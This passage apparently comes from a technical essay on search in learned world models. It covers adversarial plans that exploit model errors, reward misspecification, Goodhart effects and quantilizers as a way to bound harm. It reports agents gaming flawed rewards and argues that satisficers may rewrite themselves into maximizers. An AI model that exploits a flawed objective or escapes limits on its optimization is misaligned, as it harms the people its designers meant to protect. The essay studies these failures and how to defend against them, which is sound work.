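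A plan is adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a classifier mislabel them. Among the problems that a planner's plan from at least one round solved, the adversarial rate is the share that its final plan fails. Tian and colleagues computed this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The rate was between 14% and 68% for seven of them, 6% to 8% for four, and zero for two.

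The adversarial rate is larger than the drop in success from the best round to the last. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some round, but its final plans solved 58, so the rate counts 64 as lost. Different rounds solved different problems, and no single round solved more than about 83. Stopping every search at that round would therefore have saved about 25 problems. On Cube, the rate counts 25 problems as lost, and stopping at the best round would have saved about 9.

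These losses are not search errors. In all 61 cases on Wall and 21 on Cube where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked, so a perfect optimizer would also have rejected the working plan.

### The labelling error behind the Wall result

The steepest decline under CEM comes from a mismatch in the Wall recordings, where the dot moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. CEM found plans that exploit this error with oversized actions.

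When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The gain came from the corrections rather than the extra training. On 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 42% success with the original labels and 84% with corrected ones.

The Wall figures therefore show how badly search can do with one particular defect, and they are a poor estimate of how it does with a typical model. But the defect had gone unnoticed in a widely used release, and the validation loss did not reveal it. The defect also does not explain why search made plans worse elsewhere, such as with LeWM on Reacher, where CEM went on to fail 47% of the problems it had solved.

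Clipping every sampled action to the range of the training data is an obvious remedy for the oversized actions in the Wall plans. It raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, still below the 56% of the best unclipped round. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range before clipping, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16% afterward. The individual actions there were ordinary, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

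### Failed attempts at detection

A planner could discard adversarial plans if it could recognize them. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved at an earlier round and tested how well several scores separated later plans that still worked from those that failed. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for each score, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
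|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Scores based on the model's prediction do badly because the search has optimized that prediction. An adversarial plan's predicted end state looks like a successful one. In all but one case on Wall, it was as close to the training data as a real image is.

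### The round-trip check

A plan, unlike an adversarial image, includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues use these actions to test whether a plan is consistent with its own prediction. They train a small network $g$ on recorded data to estimate the actions between two successive embeddings. The embeddings determine only the sum of the five actions in the block between them, so $g$ estimates that sum.

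During planning, the check applies $g$ to the predicted embeddings and compares each answer with the sum $s(a_t)$ of the actions actually planned for block $t$. The average squared mismatch over the plan's $H$ blocks becomes a penalty:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a).$$

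The planner then minimizes $\tilde c$ instead of $\hat c$. The ratio of standard deviations, computed over the current round's candidates, puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty changes the choice only if it outweighs an adversarial plan's false advantage in predicted cost. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 0.5, and a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.1. The planner chooses the working plan only if the total weight on the mismatch is above 5. The check helps even if it can't reliably identify adversarial plans, as long as they tend to have larger mismatches than working plans for the same problem.

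The network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively. The table gives results for all thirteen combinations, with one plan per problem and no replanning.

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
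| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
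| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped most where the search had been losing many problems, and it often made results worse where the search had been losing few. The check gained only four points on Reacher, where joint torques act through more complicated dynamics and the sum of the actions in a block describes the block less well.

The check also doesn't make unlimited search safe. With the check, extending CEM on Wall from 30 rounds to 60 lowered success from 76% to 65%. A longer search can evidently still find plans that fail, though it takes more rounds to reach them than it does without the check. On Cube, the same extension raised success from 79% to 82%.

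With replanning, CEM alone solved 88% of the Wall problems, and CEM with the check solved 89%. The released replanning protocol stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline begins, so this result doesn't show that replanning corrects plans that 30 rounds of search have made worse. The first plan from these shorter searches solved 54% of the problems, and the second brought the total to 88%.

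### An earlier case in a chemical reactor

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues described planning as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model. They trained a network on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor and used gradient descent to plan a rapid increase in production. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

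They expected stronger optimizers to be more prone to this, and their experiments with simulated bodies partly support that. Planning caused no trouble on Cartpole, where each action is a single number. On Half-cheetah, a running robot whose actions each have six numbers, Adam failed completely, while CEM earned an average return of 10,955. Adding a penalty for trajectories unlike those in past experience raised the average to 12,796 for Adam and 12,967 for CEM. The model's errors thus hurt CEM less than Adam, but they still lowered its return.

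### Why other studies find that search helps

Several results seem to contradict Tian and colleagues. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe CEM as robust to model error, but their evidence comes from PointMaze, an easy case for CEM. Zhang and Li found that a larger search helps on Wall with a model also called DINO-WM, but they used a checkpoint that the JEPA-WM researchers trained as a baseline. That checkpoint solved 64.6% of problems with 9,000 candidates and a single plan, compared with 39% for the original release. When the two studies used the same JEPA-WM release, their results were close, at 73.6% and 71%.

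Zhang and Li compared 320 candidates with 9,000, so their results would not show a peak between the two. The distance to the target also changes what search can do. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) varied the number of CEM rounds, giving the planner either a distant final goal or a nearer target chosen by a network. The table lists these results alongside others.

| Study | Model and task | Change in search | Change in success |
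|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | DINO-WM baseline, Wall | 320 to 9,000 candidates | 16.0% to 64.6% |
| *WA-JEPA* | LeWM, Push-T | 1 to 10 rounds | 14% to 94% |
| *WA-JEPA* | LeWM, Push-T | 10 to 30 rounds | No gain |
| *Aim Short to Reach Far* | Cube, nearer target | 1 to 30 rounds | 11.7% to 62.5% |
| *Aim Short to Reach Far* | Cube, final goal | 1 to 30 rounds | 3.9% to 7.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | JEPA-WM, Metaworld | Four times the candidates | 27 to 34 of 112 |
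| Jia and colleagues | DINO-WM, Metaworld | Four times the candidates | 45 to 43 of 112 |
| Li and colleagues | INTACT, Reacher | 300 to 9,000 candidates | 100% to 85% |
| Tian and colleagues | Original DINO-WM, Wall | 11 to 60 rounds | 56% to 28% |

The large gains come from expanding searches that began with very few candidates or rounds. Early on, candidates differ greatly in true cost, so even a flawed model can pick out better ones. Later candidates are more alike, and the model's errors account for more of the differences between their scores.

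Jia and colleagues tested this explanation with predictions fixed in advance. They quadrupled CEM's candidates and asked whether tasks with larger falls in predicted cost also had larger falls in true cost. On Push-T, the rank correlations were 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, they were −0.10 and −0.02, although with DINO-WM the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks. The extra search on Metaworld lowered the predicted cost without any other benefit. Neither model's change in success there was large enough to rule out chance.

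A further experiment kept the source of the candidates constant and varied their number. On new Metaworld tasks, DINO-WM chose from random subsets of recorded demonstrations. On the tasks where the model ranked the demonstrations most accurately, larger subsets raised success from 47% to 63%. Where it ranked them least accurately, larger subsets lowered success from 42% to 32%. Jia and colleagues grouped the tasks this way after the fact, but the results show that more candidates can both help and hurt the same model.

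In the INTACT result from Li and colleagues, thirty rounds of search may have moved the plan away from the trained network's proposal and into a region where the model is less accurate. This is a guess, because they didn't compare predicted and true costs.

### Exploiting a model and exploiting an objective

All the failures so far involve model exploitation, in which the planner selects a plan because the world model is wrong about it. The classical arguments concern objective exploitation, in which the model is right and the objective is wrong. The two leave different traces:

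| | Predicted cost | True cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exploitation | Low | High | The plan fails |
| Objective exploitation | Low | Low | The plan reaches the stated goal and damages something the goal leaves out |

The round-trip check doesn't help against objective exploitation, because a plan that does exactly what the model predicts has no mismatch. The check would also make a planner better at pursuing a bad objective, since its plans would be more likely to work.

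The clearest experiments on objective exploitation use reinforcement learning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Their agents learned by trial and error directly in the simulators, so the results were not affected by errors in a learned world model.

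In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto a highway, slightly slowing the cars behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed and the reward rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. Someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted the sudden falls. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that an agent can behave well until it gains more options. But the other four flawed rewards did not cause such a fall. The agents also differed in network size, training time or the precision of their actions and observations, not in how many plans they searched.

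Studies of language models show a smoother pattern. In the experiments where Gao and colleagues saw the true score peak and then fall, larger language models did better overall but were no more prone to overoptimization. Their true scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller models, and the gap between the learned and true scores was similar. Penalizing KL divergence did not measurably improve the true score attainable at a given divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that also accounts for how much preference data was used to train the learned score. The law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, for best-of-$N$ sampling and for a method that shifts the whole output distribution.

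*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise before it falls. The behaviors available to an agent form a region with flat sides, and both the true and the proxy reward are linear functions on it. For example, suppose a reservoir holds 90 units of water for a farm and a village. The proxy reward counts the farm's water twice and the village's once, while the true reward does the reverse. An optimizer that starts from zero and follows the steepest increase in the proxy gives the farm two units for each one it gives the village. Both rewards rise until the water runs out, when the farm has 60 units and the village has 30. The proxy reward is then 150 and the true reward is 120.

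From that point, the proxy can rise only if the optimizer takes water from the village. The proxy ends at 180, with all 90 units going to the farm, and the true value falls to 90. This happens because the limit on water changes which direction the optimizer can move in, not because the proxy becomes less accurate. The paper uses this picture to derive a rule for stopping early.

For latent planners, the evidence of objective exploitation is weaker and the effects are milder. Zhang and Li's scores for actual outcomes on Push-T show that the embedding distance can rank a worse result above a better one even without prediction error. The experiment closest to the classical setting is in *IMWM*, where the planner searched in an exact simulator. Its failures were search failures, not cases of reaching the stated goal in a harmful way. These tasks leave little room for objective exploitation, since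 a plan covers a few dozen simulated actions and the goal is a picture of the desired result.

### Whether model error protects anyone

Today, a hard search finds plans that rely on errors in the model, and those plans fail. A planner with a harmful objective would therefore often fail to achieve it. These findings suggest that as models improve, this obstacle will disappear, and the same search will produce plans that achieve whatever the objective actually rewards.

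The corrected Wall model supports the last step. With it, the planner's success rate rose from 39% to 82%, with no change to the search or the objective. If reaching those goals had been harmful, the planner would have done harm about twice as often.

Model error, though, is already a weak protection. The uncorrected planner reached 39% of its goals with one plan from a full search, and 88% with two plans from shorter searches. The round-trip check also removed most of the obstacle without a better world model, raising success to 76% after a few minutes of training. A failed plan isn't necessarily harmless either, as the pressure in the simulated reactor shows. Model error blocks good plans as readily as bad ones, and it can make a dangerous plan look safe.

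A better model makes a planner more effective only where model error was the main limitation, as on Wall and Metaworld. The search in *IMWM* still failed often even with exact predictions.

A model may score better on ordinary tests and still be just as easy to exploit. Tian and colleagues recomputed some normalization statistics in LeWM's TwoRoom network, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. But CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, and its success rate barely changed. Falling validation losses are therefore a poor guide to how quickly models are becoming harder to exploit.

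Better models can also improve safety. A search can get past a guardrail by finding a plan whose harm the model misses, and a more accurate model leaves fewer such plans to find. But it also makes the planner more effective at anything the designers forgot to forbid, so whether the system becomes safer depends on how much of what matters they included in the objective and the guardrails.

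## When limited search gives a safety guarantee

Weak optimization counts as a safety margin only if three conditions hold: someone has measured how strong the search is, harm begins only at some greater strength, and something keeps the search below that strength. We can check the first two conditions for today's planners, but the third depends on how hardware and search methods develop.

The strength of the search is partly known, because the released code fixes the search budget and the base distribution, but it also depends on the cost function. Finding the strength at which harm begins is much harder.

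### Where harm begins

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as a system optimizes a flawed score harder. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Limiting search helps if the true reward rises and then falls. If it falls throughout, no amount of search is safe, and if it falls and then rises, a limit could stop the system where the true reward is lowest.

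Which of these happens can depend on the base distribution, as a small example shows. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The AI scores every outcome as people do except the crash, which it scores at 1.0.

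One of their models of optimization multiplies each outcome's starting probability by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the AI's score for the outcome and $k$ is the optimizing power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. MPPI estimates this distribution, with $k$ equal to one over the temperature. The table gives the expected value to people for two starting distributions. In both, the three outcomes without a crash are equally likely.

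| Optimizing power $k$ | Crash starts at 25% | Crash starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Any optimization makes things worse if crashes are common to begin with. If they are rare, a good deal of optimization helps, and disaster comes only at high optimization power. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world with no perfect outcome, a score that is wrong about a single outcome can be enough to cause catastrophe. Their theorem applies in the limit of unlimited optimization power, so a designer can't use it to work out how much is too much.

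*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. But it is hard to see how anyone would choose that limit without knowing the breaking point. Testing a weak system may not reveal the breaking point. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, the different ways a proxy fails tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization.

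Researchers have measured turning points for latent planners only where plans start to fail. Tian and colleagues could place the turning point on Wall at round 11 only because they executed the plan after every round. Nobody has measured where a latent planner would start to succeed at something harmful.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer offers a guarantee that doesn't require locating the breaking point. Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks plans by score, takes the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution $p$, and draws one plan at random from that fraction. It imitates the base distribution when $q = 1$ and approaches the best plan that distribution can produce as $q$ approaches zero.

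Suppose each plan $a$ does some amount of harm $h(a) \ge 0$ that the score ignores. Taylor's theorem is that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The proof takes two steps. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction $q$ of the base distribution and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so its probability $Q(a)$ of choosing any plan is at most $p(a)/q$. Therefore

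$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[h].$$

The designers don't have to know what the harm is or which plans cause it. In the railway example, when crashes have a probability of 0.1% under the base distribution, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes a crash 1% of the time and otherwise sends both trains straight. The expected value to people is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the base distribution and 0 for an exact maximizer.

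The theorem relies on a limit on how many times more likely any single plan can become. A limit on KL divergence is weaker. A search with a divergence of 1 nat can return a one-in-a-million plan in 9.5% of runs. A quantilizer with the same divergence ($q = 0.37$) returns that plan in fewer than three runs per million.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in this respect, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives short proofs. If a method makes some plan $t$ times as likely as the base distribution does, expected harm can grow by a factor of $t$, because all the harm might lie in that plan. Among methods that keep this factor at or below $1/q$ for every plan, the one with the best expected score puts as much probability as it can on the top plans, as a quantilizer does.

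Best-of-$N$ sampling also has a finite factor, because a harmful plan is at most $N$ times as likely to turn up among $N$ draws as in a single draw. For 9,000 plans the factor is 9,000, so keeping the risk of harm below 1% requires a base distribution in which fewer than one plan in 900,000 is harmful. A quantilizer with the same average rank has a factor of only about 4,500. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-$N$ has such a limit only while something caps the number of samples.

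### What the guarantee requires

The theorem bounds a quantilizer's harm by a multiple of the base distribution's harm, so it is useful only if the base distribution's harm is known to be small. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Turner and Tadepalli's results on power-seeking also apply to quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem. If most of the available outcomes involve gaining power, sampling uniformly already gains power most of the time, and a bound of ten times that probability is greater than 1, so it provides no guarantee.

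The fraction $q$ also has to stay fixed, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the bound from 10 to 10,000 times the base harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but it leaves open when an agent could safely adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

The measure of harm must also count only bad effects, without subtracting benefits that the score ignores. Suppose 90% of base plans do good worth 1 and the other 10% do damage worth 9, and the score ignores both effects. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the damaging plans have the best scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ always picks one of them and does damage worth 9. Carey extends the theorem to cover hidden benefits up to a known size, and the extended bound allows exactly this loss. If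 hidden benefits and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

Finally, the theorem covers only a single decision. Suppose a harmful result requires six successive choices, each of which the base distribution makes one time in ten. The base distribution produces that result once in a million runs. If the six choices also have the best scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes all of them every time. Over $n$ decisions, a quantilizer can make a harmful result up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely as the base distribution does. MIRI warns in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

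There are two replies to this. If the harms from each decision add up, and the base distribution is safe in every situation the system gets into, the total harm is at most $1/q$ times the sum of the base harms. The safety condition is demanding, because the system's earlier choices may have led to situations the base distribution would rarely reach. Alternatively, the system can quantilize once over complete courses of action. This restores the factor of $1/q$, but the whole course of action can then be only as unusual as the top fraction $q$ allows.

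The method has a drawback even for one decision, because the same upper bound applies to any non-negative quantity, including benefit. If actions drawn from the base distribution cure a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ cures it at most once in 10,000.

### Mild optimization and satisficers

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that paints one car pink when asked to, and then stops. The quantilizer is one proposal for such an AI. One argument for mildness is that it puts less strain on other safeguards. An AI that tries as hard as possible to minimize its side effects will find any flaw in the measure of those effects, whereas a milder one might never find it.

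The simplest mild agent is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might turn into a maximizer. A maximizer gets at least as high an expected score as a satisficer with the same goal. So if a satisficer could meet its target by some complicated strategy, it could also meet it by becoming a maximizer and then working out the strategy. If rewriting itself is easier than working out the strategy, the satisficer may find the plan to rewrite itself first.

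A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer wants nine paperclips and enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether it gets eight paperclips or moves on to a round where it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer will take the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5. A maximizer would refuse them and get ten, so it expects an average of nine.

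Another commenter replied that an agent choosing its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine paperclips. Armstrong agreed and said this supported his point, because such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. Others proposed an agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth and so has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong answered that this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. By then, the disagreement was mostly about what "satisficer" means.

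Arbital describes the problem as one of stability. A satisficer will accept building another satisficer, but it may just as readily accept building a maximizer. For a quantilizer, building a maximizer is an action like any other. If the base distribution does it once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does it at most once in 10,000.

Armstrong's objection has little force against current latent planners. Arbital exempts systems that run only fixed, known algorithms and can't build anything that does further optimization. CEM and MPPI run the same loop at every call, and a plan for moving a dot or a block can't change that loop. The objection would start to matter if a planner's actions included writing code.

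A designer can also limit how far ahead a system optimizes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training in which an overseer rewards each of an AI's steps for being sensible, which removes the incentive to set up an exploit that would earn reward later. It warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, and that researchers have tested few such methods on leading AI systems.

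### The planners as quantilizers

CEM's first round draws 300 plans from the base distribution and keeps the best 30. If the planner then executed one of those 30 at random, it would be a quantilizer. The total harm of the 30 plans can't exceed the total harm of all 300, so the planner's expected harm would be at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound holds for any cost function and any number of actions.

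The next step of the algorithm loses this bound, because CEM fits a Gaussian to the elites and draws new plans from it. If the Gaussian has mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma < 1$, measured in starting widths, the most favored plan is more likely than under the base distribution by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{2(1-\sigma^2)}\right).$$

When the plan is a single number and the cost is linear, the first refit gives $\mu = 1.755$ and $\sigma = 0.411$, and the factor is about 15.5. The mean soon stops moving, but the Gaussian keeps narrowing, so the factor eventually grows about 2.4-fold every round, with no fixed limit.

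| Procedure | Largest increase in any plan's probability |
|---|---|
| Random elite from CEM's first round | 10 times |
| Sample from CEM's Gaussian after 1 refit | 15.5 times |
| After 3 refits | About 690 times |
| After 10 refits | About 610,000 times |
| After 30 refits | About 30 trillion times |
| Best of 9,000 random plans | 9,000 times |

The rows for refits assume the one-dimensional linear case with unlimited samples. They also assume that the planner executes a random sample, whereas standard CEM executes the mean. Averaging can destroy the guarantee even without any selection. For example, if a plan has 50 numbers and the cost is flat, the 30 elites are 30 random plans. Each number in their average has a standard deviation $\sqrt{30}$ times smaller than in a single plan. The average is therefore $30^{25}$, or about $10^{37}$, times as likely as a random plan to fall near the center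 of the distribution. The smooth plans near the center may be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

MPPI's weights are bounded if every plan's cost lies between 0 and some maximum $C$, as Lei and colleagues assume. Each of the $M$ samples then contributes between $e^{-C/\lambda}$ and 1 to the normalizing sum, so no weight can exceed $e^{C/\lambda}/M$. If the planner drew one plan at random with these weights as probabilities, its expected harm would be at most $e^{C/\lambda}$ times the base harm. That factor is 10 when the temperature $\lambda$ is $0.43C$ and about 22,000 when it is $0.1C$.

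But MPPI executes the weighted average, which may be a plan that the base distribution almost never produces. When the obstacle was in the dot's path, the average of two safe routes hit it. Repeated updates add another problem, because each one moves the Gaussian without narrowing it. Plans far enough in the direction of the move become more likely by an arbitrarily large factor, unless the planner restricts the range of the actions.

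Gradient descent has no bound either, because it can move starting plans from a wide region to nearly the same place. In the toy example with a false dip, some plans look successful but leave the dot at the wall. Gradient descent raised the chance of such a plan from about one in seven billion to 84%, a factor of roughly six billion.

A penalty on unusual plans doesn't restore the guarantee. Carey points out that in a continuous space, any method that settles on one plan can do unlimited harm, even if it maximizes a mixture of score and resemblance to demonstrations. The penalty that Boney and colleagues used for unfamiliar trajectories and the round-trip check both work this way. They can make bad plans less attractive, but they don't limit how much more often the search picks a bad plan than the base distribution would.

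Engineers could get the factor of 10 today by executing a random elite from CEM's first round, but the planner would perform much worse. On Push-T, for example, LeWM solves only a small share of problems after one round.

### Random noise and human demonstrations

Even a factor of 10 is reassuring only if the base distribution is safe. The planners start from Gaussian noise over motor commands. For a dot in two rooms, any distribution is safe. For a robot arm working near people, random commands are fairly safe, but this is because independent random movements mostly cancel, so the arm jitters in place and seldom does anything useful or harmful.

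Noise that makes distant goals easier to reach also makes distant hazards easier to reach. In the earlier example of 25 horizontal moves, holding each action for five steps raised the chance of ending at least 25 units to the right from one in 3.5 million to one in 79. If a person were standing there instead of a goal, then with a factor of 10, the bound on the chance of reaching them would be one in 350,000 for independent noise but about one in 8 for held actions.

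An engineer could test the base distribution by executing random plans from it and counting accidents. To keep harm below one plan in 10,000 with a factor of 10, fewer than one in 100,000 of these random plans can cause harm. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 random plans without an accident, all executed in situations like the ones where the system will work.

Human behavior is a more promising base distribution, because people avoid many harms without being told to. Someone carrying a box across a room will usually walk around a vase, even if the instructions don't mention it. Carey's key assumption is that the demonstrations show whatever the teacher leaves out of the objective, and random noise doesn't show these things. Carey also notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 for planning with a learned model.

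Carey tested the idea on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent got credit for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot got credit for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the ordinary score, which a player can easily raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the designer didn't want the player to do that. The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring share of several hundred to several thousand human games.

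In all three, an agent trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. On Hopper, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of all the games, but on the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game where the theorem's conditions held. The learned quantilizers also only approximated the distribution in the theorem, so their results could fall short of its guarantee.

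Recorded behavior also makes latent planners more capable, as Jia and colleagues found when they put recorded action sequences into CEM's first round. But their search then continued through its remaining rounds, so the better starting point did not bound the harm. A planner that only chose among demonstrations would have a bound on harm equal to the number of demonstrations it compared.

Human demonstrations don't always provide a safe base for a quantilizer. People sometimes cut corners, and if that improves the score, the quantilizer will select the demonstrations where they did. A very accurate model of what a person would do next may give nearly all its probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer few alternatives to choose from. And if no person has managed a task, there are no successful demonstrations to imitate.

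## Whether the limits on search will last

The released planners have no guarantee like a quantilizer's, so any protection that weak search provides today will last only as long as the search stays weak. Developers can improve a planner in four main ways: scoring more candidates in the same time, starting from better candidates, estimating what happens after the plan ends, and aiming at nearer targets. Each removes a different part of the gap between the planner and the ideal maximizer.

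### More candidates in the same time

A graphics processor can score hundreds of plans in parallel, so a larger batch need not take longer. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) measured this for TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning system that plans with MPPI in a learned latent model. On DMControl, a collection of simulated bodies, increasing the number of candidates per round from 64 to 512 raised the time per decision from 26.9 to 27.3 milliseconds and the average return from 639 to 820.

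Rounds can't run in parallel, because each depends on the one before, but programmers can reduce the computation in each round. Li and colleagues noticed that several planners encode the current image and the goal image again in every round, although neither changes during a search. Encoding them once made a 30-round search with one model 2.45 times as fast and changed no outcome in matched tests.

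Faster hardware and more efficient code let planners search more, even without new search methods. This reduces only search error, and each doubling of the number of random plans adds just one bit of optimization.

### Proposals from a trained network

A planner gains more if its initial candidates are good. TD-MPC2 trains a policy alongside its world model and uses the policy to supply some of the candidates in each search. MPPI scores these together with its random samples.

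The table gives averages from Goh and colleagues over 103 tasks. MyoSuite simulates muscles, and ManiSkill2, like Metaworld, simulates robot arms.

| Controller | DMControl, return | Metaworld, success | MyoSuite, success | ManiSkill2, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with 512 candidates per round | 820 | 84% | 40% | 65% |
| Planner with 64 candidates per round | 639 | 85% | 24% | 63% |
| The planner's policy without search | 560 | 82% | 18% | 48% |

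The search adds almost nothing to the policy on Metaworld but a lot on DMControl. The ManiSkill2 averages are too uncertain to support a comparison.

Search adds little in *INTACT* (Sun, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), where it can start from a trained network's proposal. The network learned to predict recorded actions from the current embedding and its difference from the goal embedding. Without search, it solved an average of 95.33% of problems on LeWM's four standard tasks and took 2.9 to 5.5 milliseconds per call. Searching 384 candidates close to the network's plan raised the average to 96.86%. CEM with the same world models and 9,000 candidates, but starting from random noise, scored 16 points lower.

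Two different systems named LeWAM appeared in October 2026. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train an encoder, a predictor and a policy together. Their planner draws 32 plans from the policy, improves each with five gradient steps and returns the one with the lowest predicted cost, scoring 192 plans in all. On tasks that involve physical contact, it averaged 89.7% success, compared with 28.6% for LeWM with CEM, and planned 32.3 times as fast. On Transport, a task for two robot arms, LeWAM solved 83.3% of problems. LeWM with CEM solved 2.8%, no better than the 3.3% solved by a controller that doesn't move.

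Some of that gain comes from a better model, because LeWAM still did better than LeWM on Cube when Fu and colleagues removed the policy and planned with CEM instead. Distant goals remain hard even with good proposals. On Puzzle, where a robot arm presses buttons in the right order, LeWAM's success rate fell from 74% for goals 25 steps away to 3.3% for goals 100 steps away.

The other LeWAM, from *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), searches over the random noise that a trained policy turns into actions, so every candidate is one the policy could have produced. The search improved average performance but is slow.

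Trained proposals mainly reduce search error. They can also reduce model error, by keeping the candidates close to behavior the model has seen. Some of the evidence comes from MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games by searching a tree of possible moves in a learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) removed the policy that guides the search. Search with the learned model then failed completely in two of three games, Lunar Lander and Breakout, possibly because the policy had been keeping it away from places where the model is inaccurate. A good policy also mattered in *Dream-MPC*, most of all for problems with many action dimensions. The Gaussian that replaced it used 512 candidates and extra rounds of optimization, and planning took five to ten times as long.

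### An estimate of what comes after the plan

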